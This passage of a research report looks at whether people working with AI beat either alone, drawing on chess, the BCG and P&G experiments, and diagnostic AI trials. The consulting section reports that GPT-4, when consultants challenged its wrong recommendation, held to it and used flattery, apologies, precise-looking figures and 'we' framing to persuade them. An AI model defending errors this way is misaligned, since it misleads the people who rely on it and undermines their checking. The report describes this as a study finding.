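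With Maia and Leela about equally strong, Maia alone averaged 0.40 points per game and Leela alone 0.35. A manager that chose between their moves at random scored in between. When a strong engine evaluated both moves and chose one, the team showed synergy, outscoring both players with 0.48 to 0.50, but that engine could have scored 0.94 by playing its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein think it chose poorly because it judged each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game. A manager trained only on results scored 0.54 without being given the two recommended moves. It had learned which positions suited which player, much as Cramton and Stephen had learned the habits of their engines. It had also learned some chess, since it gave more weight to pieces under attack, so a centaur who knew nothing about the game would probably fail.

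The researchers then replaced Leela with increasingly strong versions and made the opponent stronger to match. Both kinds of manager still produced synergy with the first of these versions, but neither did with the next two. The weaker player still offered good moves, but only rarely, and the managers couldn't identify them.

Another manager, which the researchers called an oracle, showed how much those rare moves could help. With it, even the most unequal team beat Leela alone. But the oracle chose moves by playing out each option against an exact copy of the opponent, which no person can do. Maia is also only a stand-in for a person, and real centaurs could investigate a position instead of picking one of two moves. The simulation shows why help becomes harder to give as the partner improves, but not how much a real person could still contribute.

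### Draws in correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days to think about each move, and a tournament can last for years. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines, so every serious player is in effect a centaur (a person playing with a computer's help) with plenty of time. The figures for the first 32 world championship finals come from the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA), and those for the last two come from ICCF reports.

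| Final | Years | Games drawn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 22 of 85 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 52 of 120 | 43.3% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 43 of 120 | 35.8% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 74 of 136 | 54.4% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 71 of 105 | 67.6% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 90 of 120 | 75.0% |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 120 of 136 | 88.2% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 127 of 136 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 121 of 136 | 89.0% |
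| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 119 of 136 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 126 of 136 | 92.6% |
| 34th | from 2024 | all those finished by August 2026 | 100% so far |

Players win by playing better even less often than these numbers suggest. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of the 17 games that weren't drawn. In the 33rd, all ten wins followed the sudden death of one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, and ten people shared the title (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The 2026 edition of Tani's report says that 54% of the games in the 34th final have finished, "unfortunately all in draws!"

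Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, has described an earlier win that depended on a move the engines had undervalued. A published opening guide and the engines of the time favored castling, which won a pawn but led to an endgame his opponent could draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he won more than fifty moves later. The engines hadn't looked far enough ahead to see the difference. By the time he won the title, he had only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error, as he reports in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). In another game, he spent 37 moves maneuvering to make his opponent advance a single pawn. Forcing the next advance would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw. He tried something else, and the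 game was drawn.

Edwards blames the rise in draws on engines based on neural networks, which he says had taken over in the previous two years. They may well have removed the last chances to win, but draws had already reached 88% in the final that ended in 2014, too early for these engines to explain the whole rise. Steady improvement in older engines, better databases and faster computers probably caused most of it.

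The draws are also limited evidence about how much people contribute. Chess is probably a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake, so when both teams avoid such mistakes, neither can show that it is better, with or without a person. No unaided engine enters these finals, so the results don't show how one would do. They do show that skilled people with similar engines and months to think can hardly ever win by outplaying each other, as Edwards used to.

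### What became of the claim

The idea that a person with a computer beats a computer alone spread well beyond chess, and people kept repeating it after the evidence had changed. In 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see much remaining advantage for centaurs. In 2017, the year an engine won the Ultimate Challenge, Kasparov was still confident that a centaur with the right operator could beat the best machines. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a Communications of the ACM column that cites work from 2022, uses freestyle chess as its model and concludes that there is "nothing better than a human expert augmented with a competent machine," which was a reasonable summary of chess in 2005 but was out of date by the time of the column.

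According to Ciancarini and Pareschi, as engines improve, a person who overrules them on individual moves has fewer chances to help and just as many to do harm, but choosing and configuring the engines may still be useful. The later freestyle winners fit this account, but the near-disappearance of wins in correspondence chess suggests that choosing and configuring engines can become less useful too. People can also learn from an engine and then play without it. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2025 experiment by Schut and colleagues in which four elite grandmasters studied ideas extracted from the chess program AlphaZero and afterwards performed better. This form of augmentation doesn't depend on the person being able to improve the machine's play.

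### Why chess reveals little about framing

The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and who has won, so nobody in these tournaments had to decide what the problem was or what would count as success. Most positions after the opening are new to everyone, but one known method applies to all of them, which is to search ahead and evaluate the resulting positions. Cramton and Stephen also needed some judgment about people to guess what Dobrov would play.

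Chess is more informative about solving problems, because the result of a game is easy to check but the quality of a single move often isn't. Edwards checked his old correspondence games with neural-network engines and found serious errors in almost all of them, including games he had been proud of for years. Centaurs therefore had to choose between moves without knowing which was right, as people often do when they use AI on harder problems. In chess, though, players can eventually find their mistakes with a stronger engine.

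The organizers, however, now have a framing problem, because they have to decide what a championship should measure if the best players draw every game. Edwards mentions a 2023 proposal for a new tiebreaker. In *ICCF tries to value draws*, a computer-chess forum thread started by Uski, one member describes a trial event in which the organizers prescribe the openings so that games don't all start from the usual balanced position. The federation's rules committee also discussed a separate division without engines, but ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director* lists it among the ideas that failed to win majority support. Engine analysis can't settle which of these to adopt, because the choice depends on what the players want from the game. Many still want to play it as it is, judging by entries for the preliminary stage, which rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026.

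## Consultants and product developers working with AI

A consultant who recommends a strategy may never learn whether a better one was available. Two large field experiments tested how AI affects this kind of work. The first, in 2023, studied consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The second, run by an overlapping team in 2024, studied product developers at Procter & Gamble (P&G), a consumer goods company. The participants were professionals doing tasks much like their usual work, but someone else had chosen the problems, so the results mainly concern how people work with AI once a problem has been chosen.

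### The consulting experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), released as a working paper in September 2023, reports the first experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 758 early-career consultants to either a set of product-development tasks (385 people) or a strategy case (373 people). Everyone first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly divided the consultants within each set into three groups. One worked without AI, one used GPT-4 (OpenAI's most capable model at the time), and one used GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to write instructions for it. Good work could affect the consultants' bonuses.

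The product-development set had 18 tasks about creating a shoe for a neglected market or sport. The tasks included proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments, drafting a press release and writing a memo to inspire employees. Three graders, who didn't know which consultants had used AI, scored each answer from 1 to 10.

In the strategy case, consultants had to tell the chief executive of a fictional company which of its three brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The recommendation was either right or wrong. Other graders, who didn't know the right answer, scored how coherent and persuasive each memo was.

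| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Strategy case: right answer | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Strategy case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Strategy case: coherence and persuasiveness (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 did more work, worked faster, and scored about a third higher than those without it. Consultants who had scored in the bottom half on the first task gained the most, but those in the top half gained too. To check the scores, the researchers hired design students with experience in footwear. AI raised scores by 12% to 14% when these students judged only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, and by 36% to 39% when they graded the answers to all 18 tasks. AI may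 therefore have helped more with developing and presenting ideas than with coming up with them.

On the strategy case, consultants with GPT-4 were on average 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. They also wrote more persuasive memos, even when their recommendation was wrong, so a chief executive would have been less likely to notice the mistake.

Neither part of the experiment measured GPT-4 working alone, so the shoe tasks show augmentation but can't show synergy. The strategy case shows neither, since consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it.

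### What being outside the model's ability meant

Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the phrase "jagged technological frontier" for the boundary between tasks where AI helps people and tasks where it makes them do worse. The frontier is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person may lie on opposite sides. They placed the shoe tasks inside the frontier and the strategy case outside it.

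The spreadsheet in the strategy case seemed to contain everything a consultant needed, but details in the interviews changed what the numbers meant. In a hypothetical case of this kind, one brand's sales might look strong until a manager mentions that they came from a promotion the company will not repeat. The researchers tested and revised the case until they were satisfied that consultants couldn't solve it by pasting the materials into GPT-4. Consultants using GPT-4 could still reach the right answer, but they had to guide the model to it or work it out themselves.

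The researchers chose the case because GPT-4 handled it badly, and they tested only one, so the 19-point loss can't show how often consultants meet such problems. It does show that the consultants couldn't reliably tell that the model was failing, even though they had experience with this kind of case from BCG's hiring process.

Training didn't help the consultants recognize the limits of what GPT-4 could do well. On the shoe tasks, the group with training did slightly better than the group with GPT-4 alone. On the strategy case, the trained group did 11 percentage points worse, although that difference could be due to chance. Learning to get more out of the model may have made people more willing to trust it.

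### How consultants came to accept a wrong answer

Some consultants didn't check GPT-4's recommendations, while others asked it to justify them or pointed out inconsistencies. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 consultants who challenged the model in this way. The researchers used a record of 4,339 prompts to classify the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

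The AI's replies changed as a consultant kept pushing. At first they contained more statistics and more arguments for the original recommendation. When the consultant raised further doubts, the replies offered apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency, but the recommendation stayed the same. If the consultant still persisted, the replies combined more kinds of appeal. They played down errors, set out calculations that looked precise, and used "we" as if the consultant and the AI were partners. A consultant could spend a long time checking and come away with more reasons to believe something false, all of them from the AI they were checking.

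The records show what GPT-4 wrote, but measuring how many wrong answers its persuasion caused would require a comparison with a more neutral model. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, raises two other objections. The model dates from 2023, and he isn't sure that the case has a correct answer. If it doesn't, the model was only defending its own view. However, 84% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the official answer from the same evidence, which weakens the second objection. Consultants at one firm may share habits of thought, but that much agreement suggests that the evidence favored that answer.

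The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and having separate AI systems criticize the first one's output. Checking facts addresses the error more directly, because the missing details were in the interview notes that every consultant had.

### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

The average for consultants with GPT-4 combines people who used it very differently. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) sort the 244 consultants who had GPT-4 for the strategy case by whether the consultant or GPT-4 selected what needed doing, and which of them decided how to do it. BCG had already set the overall question, so "what needed doing" refers to the parts of the analysis.

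Centaurs, 14% of the consultants, kept control of both. The word has a narrower meaning here than in chess. They asked GPT-4 for specific things, such as background on an industry or better wording for their own text. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a consultant who asked how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel.

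The cyborgs, 60% of participants, chose what to do but largely let GPT-4 determine how to do it. They worked with it throughout, breaking the case into steps, adding data, questioning its output and asking it to try again.

Self-automators, 27% of participants, let GPT-4 decide both what to do and how to do it. They typically pasted all the materials into one or two prompts and accepted the output. According to the Harvard institute, 44% of them changed nothing in the output, and the rest made only superficial edits. Nobody used the remaining combination, in which the AI decides what to do and the person decides how.

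Centaurs gave the right recommendation most often. Their memos and the cyborgs' were about equally persuasive, and the self-automators' were less so. Cyborgs checked a lot, but often by asking GPT-4, and its confident replies sometimes led them to drop their doubts.

According to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, centaurs deepened their knowledge of business, cyborgs became better at solving problems with AI, and self-automators did neither. These differences could matter more to a firm than the result of one case, because today's junior consultants will later have to judge AI's work.

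These results don't show that consultants in general would do better by working as centaurs. Consultants weren't randomly assigned to the patterns, so those who kept control may have been better analysts to begin with, and there were only about 34 of them. Their advantage in accuracy also depended on a case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. If a newer model got it right, the self-automators would probably be the most accurate group, though they would still have learned nothing. A centaur's independent analysis would then mostly add chances for error, much as the claims handler's judgment did once her AI improved.

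### The Procter & Gamble experiment

The P&G experiment came closer to novel problems, because the participants worked on real, long-standing needs of their own business units, and no answer key existed. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports results for 791 employees who took part in a one-day online workshop between May and July 2024. About half worked in research and development (R&D), and the others had commercial jobs such as marketing. Their units make products for baby care, feminine care, grooming and oral care.

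The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from R&D and one from the commercial side, which is how P&G normally starts developing a product. The AI was a tool built on GPT-4, and its users had an hour of training. Every person or pair came up with five ideas, selected one and developed it into a proposal. Experts in business and technology scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. Participants competed for a chance to have their proposals presented to the heads of their units.

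| | Proposals | Quality, compared with people alone | Average words | Among the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 154 | 0 | 381 | 5.8% |
| Pair | 115 | +0.24 | 412 | 9.5% |
| Person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 886 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 925 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, which is why the researchers call AI a "teammate". For people working alone, AI raised quality by 0.43 standard deviations if they regularly developed products and by 0.32 if they didn't. Among employees who didn't regularly develop products, having a human partner but no AI made almost no difference (0.02). People with AI also reported more enthusiasm for the work.

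The evidence for adding AI to a pair is less clear. Pairs with AI scored higher than pairs without it and produced a larger share of the top proposals, but neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. When AI was available, adding a second person barely improved the average quality of the work.

Length may have influenced the judges too. Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, and a proposal that includes more can look better without describing a better product. The judges' scores also don't measure how well the products would sell, though the best ideas were good enough to enter P&G's development process.

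Because participants had to generate ideas before selecting one, the researchers could examine the two steps separately. AI raised the average quality of the ideas. But pairs without AI picked the idea the judges rated highest about half the time, compared with only about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. Picking at random would have worked 20% of the time. The difference between the best and worst of the five ideas was about the same with and without AI, so AI users don't seem to have had an obviously harder choice. They still ended up with better ideas because they had better ones to choose from.

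The researchers suggest several explanations, including that the AI may have flattered participants and that people may have understood ideas less well when they hadn't developed them themselves. They didn't test these explanations, and they note that participants may not have used AI for the selection at all. But the result fits the broader finding from the laboratory experiments that people with AI do relatively better at creating than at deciding.

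The experiment doesn't establish how much people contributed to the proposals. Many AI users kept more than 75% of the AI's sentences, while others kept none. Those who kept most of the text may have guided the AI carefully with their prompts or hardly at all. The experiment also had no group of proposals written by AI alone, so it shows that people did better with AI than without it (augmentation) but can't show that they also did better than AI alone (synergy).

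Both companies contributed to the research about them. Three of the consulting study's nine authors worked for BCG, which also collected the data. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the second study, discloses that P&G gave money to the Harvard institute and that one author had been a paid consultant to P&G. Both research teams registered their plans before collecting data, which made it harder to report only flattering results, and the BCG study did report that AI could do serious damage.

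### Whether the person or the AI should go first

Companies often have AI produce options for people to choose from. The P&G results give some reason to doubt that this is always best, since AI users were worse at choosing. But neither field experiment tested the order of work, because participants with AI could use it whenever they liked.

*Modelling AI-Human Collaboration as a Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025) compares the two orders in a computer simulation, with no human participants or actual AI system. The best results came when a capable simulated person started the search and the simulated AI refined it.

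In the simulation, the "person" and the "AI" each make a series of yes-or-no choices, recorded as 1 (good) or 0 (bad). A series scores the share of its choices that are 1, and the joint score is the average of the two. The AI makes more choices than the person. Whoever goes second starts from some of the first one's choices. When the AI goes second, it follows this rule, where C is the number of earlier choices it considers at a time:

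next choice = 1 if the average of the C choices considered is at least 0.5; otherwise 0

Suppose C is 4 and a capable person has chosen 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The AI averages the first four choices, gets 0.75 and chooses 1. It then moves along by one and chooses 1 again, and it keeps choosing 1 however long its series is. If a less capable person has chosen 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, the AI chooses 0 every time by the same rule.

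This explains the main result, and also Sen and Jakkaraju's stranger finding that after a weak start by the person, an AI that switches from the rule to random choices does better than one that keeps following it. In the example, random choices would be right about half the time, while the rule would continue the person's mistakes indefinitely.

Both results occur because the simulated AI copies the majority of what came before. A real language model can disagree with a poor first draft or spoil a good one, but the simulated AI can do neither. The paper also describes the person's rule inconsistently. In the text, people give more weight to their latest choices, but the printed formula gives the most weight to the oldest. The simulation makes "expert first" worth testing but is not strong evidence for it. The consultants provide weak support for the idea, since the centaurs, who used GPT-4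 partly to refine their own work, were the most accurate.

Sen and Jakkaraju's practical example is more convincing than their model. An expert decides what the problem is, then asks a language model for a particular statistical analysis of prices and demand, naming the variables and the method. The expert will usually get something more useful than someone who asks it to "analyze this price-demand data".

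### Using AI to find the problem

Management researchers call this earlier work problem finding. Sabbah and Li (2025), in *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates*, divide it into discovering that a problem exists and defining it, which together cover much of what this report calls choosing and framing. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiment or simulation. It combines previous research into a framework and illustrates it with two cases, one in product development and one in social innovation.

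Sabbah and Li argue that people are held back by how much information they can take in and by what Simon called satisficing, or accepting the first option that is good enough. People satisfice when they define problems as well as when they solve them. Managers also tend to start discussing solutions before they understand what is wrong. A language model could help by searching more widely and offering other ways to frame the situation. But its output can also be biased or made up, and it does less well as problems become less structured, so Sabbah and Li want people to keep judging the results.

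Earlier research suggests that time spent on the problem is worthwhile. Sabbah and Li cite a 1976 study by Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi, in which artists who spent longer exploring what to make produced work that judges found more original. It is less clear whether a language model improves this stage, given what Shin and colleagues found with designers.

The P&G experiment provides indirect evidence that AI can affect how people frame a problem. Among people working alone without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Each profession seems to have been inclined to see a business need as its own kind of problem, and AI made people less likely to do so. The evidence is indirect because the judges rated how technical the solutions were, not how people had understood the need. If people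 had more framings, someone would still have to select one, and selection is where P&G's AI users were weakest.

### How far the results still hold

Both experiments used versions of GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and neither appears to have a published replication with a 2025 or 2026 model. Their exact numbers therefore describe results with early chatbots. Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that a new model can bring any given task inside the frontier. In Back Bay Battery, a business simulation widely used in strategy courses, several models from late 2024 and early 2025 outscored the average of past MBA students. A current model might well identify what the interviews changed in the BCG case.

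If so, using AI on that case would now make consultants more accurate, and relying on it heavily would be sensible. A more durable finding is that people had trouble telling which tasks the model would fail at, and its fluent writing made this harder. Better models don't automatically remove that difficulty. They fail less often, which reduces the overall harm but also gives people less practice in spotting failures. The persuasion results are harder to apply to newer models, because companies can train a model to respond differently when someone challenges it.

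The P&G result may also be different now. In 2024, the employees had to prompt the AI and put together a proposal. An AI agent could now take P&G's description of a business need, generate many more than five ideas and write up several of them. It would be useful to repeat the study with such an agent working alone as one of the conditions, and to have people and AI each select from the same ideas.

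## Doctors, patients and AI diagnosing difficult cases

Unlike a proposal for a new product, a diagnosis usually turns out to be right or wrong, although it may take an operation or months of treatment to find out. Researchers can therefore compare how well doctors and AI systems solve old cases with known answers. In October 2026 Microsoft published such a comparison in the journal *Science*, testing MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), which works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. Most medical AI instead takes in all the symptoms, laboratory results and images at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

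### How a simulated case unfolds

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the procedure. The researchers took 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes difficult cases to teach doctors. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a tumor few doctors will ever see, which lowered a newborn's blood sugar.

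The doctor or AI system solving a case first sees two or three sentences about it. One case starts with a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat, swelling and bleeding haven't improved with antimicrobial drugs. The solver can then ask about her history or a physical examination, order a test, or commit to a final diagnosis.

A language model called the Gatekeeper has the whole case file and gives out only what the solver asks for. It turns down vague requests and doesn't interpret results. If the solver orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the solver was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as possible problems, and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis. Another model compares the solver's diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if the patient's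 treatment would be largely the same. The researchers also estimate what the tests would have cost.

MAI-DxO is a procedure in which a general-purpose language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks the tests that would best tell them apart. A third looks for evidence against the top-ranked disease, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

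One patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, the system asked about hand sanitizer before ordering anything. The simulated patient admitted drinking it, and the system reached the right diagnosis for $795.

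### High scores, but no team

MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The physicians were generalists, each working alone, who would normally refer the hardest of these patients to a specialist. In the 2025 version, 21 doctors with a median of 12 years' experience spent about 12 minutes on each case, and the best of them got 41% right. The 47-point gap on the very hard cases therefore measures the AI's lead over one generalist, and it might be much smaller against a hospital's specialists. The emergency cases are a fairer test of generalists, and the gap there was 33 points.

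The reported results don't include a group of physicians working with MAI-DxO. In the 2025 version, the researchers barred doctors from using any language model, to measure the doctors' own ability. Without a score for doctors using the system, the study can't show augmentation or synergy, or that a hospital would get 83% by giving it to its doctors.

If a physician's successes on the very hard cases were unrelated to the AI's, a rough calculation suggests that the physician would be right where the AI was wrong on about 6% of cases (0.36 × 0.17). A physician who always knew which answer to believe would therefore raise accuracy from the AI's 83% to 89%. But the AI would be right where the physician was wrong on about 53% of cases (0.83 × 0.64). When only one of them was right, it would be the AI nine times out of ten, so a physician who overruled it freely would lose more than those six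 points. On the emergency cases, only the physician would be right on about 9% of cases, and only the AI on 42%. In reality, both probably fail on many of the same cases, which would leave the physician less to add.

Much of MAI-DxO's ability comes from the language model underneath. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with only a short, simple prompt, and that MAI-DxO's panel added about four points. The newer GPT-5.5 gained more from the panel, rising from 72% to almost 87%, so a newer model doesn't necessarily need such help less. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel. People designed the panel with advice from physicians, so the AI was using a human method even when no human was working on the case.

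### Who turned the patient into a case

Doctors had done a lot of the work before MAI-DxO received the first sentence of a case. They had examined a real patient, decided which complaints were worth recording, made the diagnosis and written it all up. Much of this work was turning a patient's report of feeling terrible into findings such as a fever, a blood count and a shadow on a lung scan, which are much easier to apply medical knowledge to.

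MAI-DxO had to decide what to ask, so it did more of this work than earlier systems had in tests that gave them the whole write-up. But the Gatekeeper always replies in clinical language, while a real patient might forget when the pain started, misunderstand the question, or deny having drunk hand sanitizer.

The choice of cases also framed part of the problem in advance, because every patient from the journal had a disease to find and none had a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues point out that they therefore couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose an illness in someone who didn't have it. A doctor in a clinic first has to decide whether there is anything to investigate. The emergency cases in the 2026 study are closer to ordinary practice. They came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a dataset of visits to American emergency care, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). These records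 still contain only what hospital staff noticed and chose to write down.

### When patients describe the problem themselves

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment on what can happen when patients use AI without a professional involved. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. Each worked through up to two of ten written scenarios, whose conditions ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to imagine having the symptoms, choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice.

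Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions without knowing the intended answers. The conditions would be routine for a doctor but were novel problems for many participants.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

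| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person with the model picks the right level | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

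People with a chatbot picked the right level of care about as often as people without one, but those without one had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Giving people a model that was right more than 90% of the time therefore produced neither augmentation nor synergy.

The table shows that information was lost at two points. The first was between the person and the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the person's first message left out some of the information the model needed. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. Doctors interview patients partly to prevent this, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

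The models contributed to the problem too. One reply focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the illness. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Even more relevant conditions were lost between the model's suggestions and the person's answer. On average, a relevant condition came up in 69% of conversations, but at most about a third of final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions people listed in their answers, 39% were correct, so people were hardly better than chance at picking from the suggestions. P&G's product developers had much the same trouble selecting one of their AI-assisted ideas.

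The scoring may exaggerate this second loss. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one matching condition, so longer lists had a better chance, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. But they did no better on the level of care, where everyone gave exactly one answer.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than people did. This is a reason to be cautious about MAI-DxO's scores, because the Gatekeeper is also a language model. It is meant to report accurately from a case file, so it resembles a real patient even less than the simulated patients did.

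The experiment was limited because its participants read symptoms that doctors had described, rather than having to notice them in their own bodies. Someone who was really ill might try harder, or be too frightened to think clearly. All three models are now old, and a current chatbot may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or just widen the gap between what the model can do alone and what people get from it.

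### Doctors with GPT-4 in 2023

Lack of medical knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because doctors had also failed to benefit much from a capable model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) describes a trial in late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their normal resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, and a random half also had GPT-4. The cases described real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 couldn't have learned the answers in training.

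The physicians named three possible diagnoses for each case, gave evidence for and against each, chose one and proposed next steps. Graders awarded points for every part without knowing who had used GPT-4. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The estimated difference between the two groups of physicians was two points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

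However, the model relied on clinicians to choose and summarize the facts in each case, and on the researchers to test and refine its prompt. Its score is also based on only three attempts at each of the six cases. Goh and colleagues warn against using the result to justify AI diagnosis without a physician's oversight, partly because the trial didn't test interviewing patients or collecting data.

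The doctors may have gained so little because they wrote poor prompts, or because they stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions, which would be under-reliance. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested neither explanation. Inexperience may also have contributed, since 14 of the 50 physicians had used such a model once or never.

The same model, GPT-4, did help doctors with open-ended questions about how to manage a patient's care. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of 92 physicians that ran from November 2023 to April 2024, those with GPT-4 scored higher on these questions than those with only their usual resources. The questions had no single right answer, so a physician could add a good suggestion from the model to a plan without first deciding which of two diagnoses to believe.

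### Changing the order of work

A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), kept the cases and the scoring but changed how doctors and AI worked together. It enrolled 70 physicians between December 2024 and January 2025 and gave them a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. Before starting, the physicians watched a short demonstration of how to paste the entire case into the system. Pasting the whole case avoids the loss of information that Bean and colleagues found when people described cases in their own words.

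In one group, physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers. In the other, they answered first and then pasted in the case and their answers. The AI produced its own analysis, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticized both. The physician could then discuss the case further and revise the answers.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| 2023: doctors with usual resources | 74% |
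| 2023: doctors with GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot | 76% |
| 2023: GPT-4 alone | 92% |
| 2024–2025: doctors with usual resources | 75% |
| 2024–2025: doctor answers first, then the AI | 82% |
| 2024–2025: AI answers first, then the doctor | 85% |
| 2024–2025: AI alone | 87% or 90% |

(The 2023 scores are medians and the later ones are averages. The paper gives the AI's own score as 90% in its abstract and 87% in its results.)

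Both arrangements produced augmentation, but the evidence is stronger for putting the AI first. That group's score is compared with the 75% that doctors in the other group scored on their first answers, and doctors were randomly assigned to the two groups. When doctors answered first, some of the rise from 75% to 82% could have come from looking at the case again.

Neither arrangement produced synergy. The AI alone scored highest, though its lead over the teams could be due to chance.

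The order made no clear difference to the total score, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient. This goes against Sen and Jakkaraju's simulation, in which the best results came when a capable person went first. One possible reason is that the AI's second opinion wasn't really independent. Its instructions were to analyze the case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced its analysis anyway. If a doctor had missed something, the AI might then have missed it too.

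The new design may not explain all of the improvement over 2023, because the trials differed in other ways. Only 16% of the physicians in the first trial used language models every week. In the second, 42% of the doctor-first group and 33% of the AI-first group used generative AI frequently. The second trial also had no group with an ordinary chatbot, so we can't separate the effects of the design, the demonstration and the doctors' greater experience. Training could also matter, and Goh and colleagues suggested teaching doctors to write better prompts. But there is some reason to doubt this would help, since training didn't help the consultants on the strategy case in the BCG experiment.

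*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology study, found that the format of GPT-4's explanations affected physicians' accuracy. The 2024 meta-analysis found no detectable effect from whether an AI explained itself, so it may be more useful to study how AI systems present their explanations.

### Whether doctors should step back

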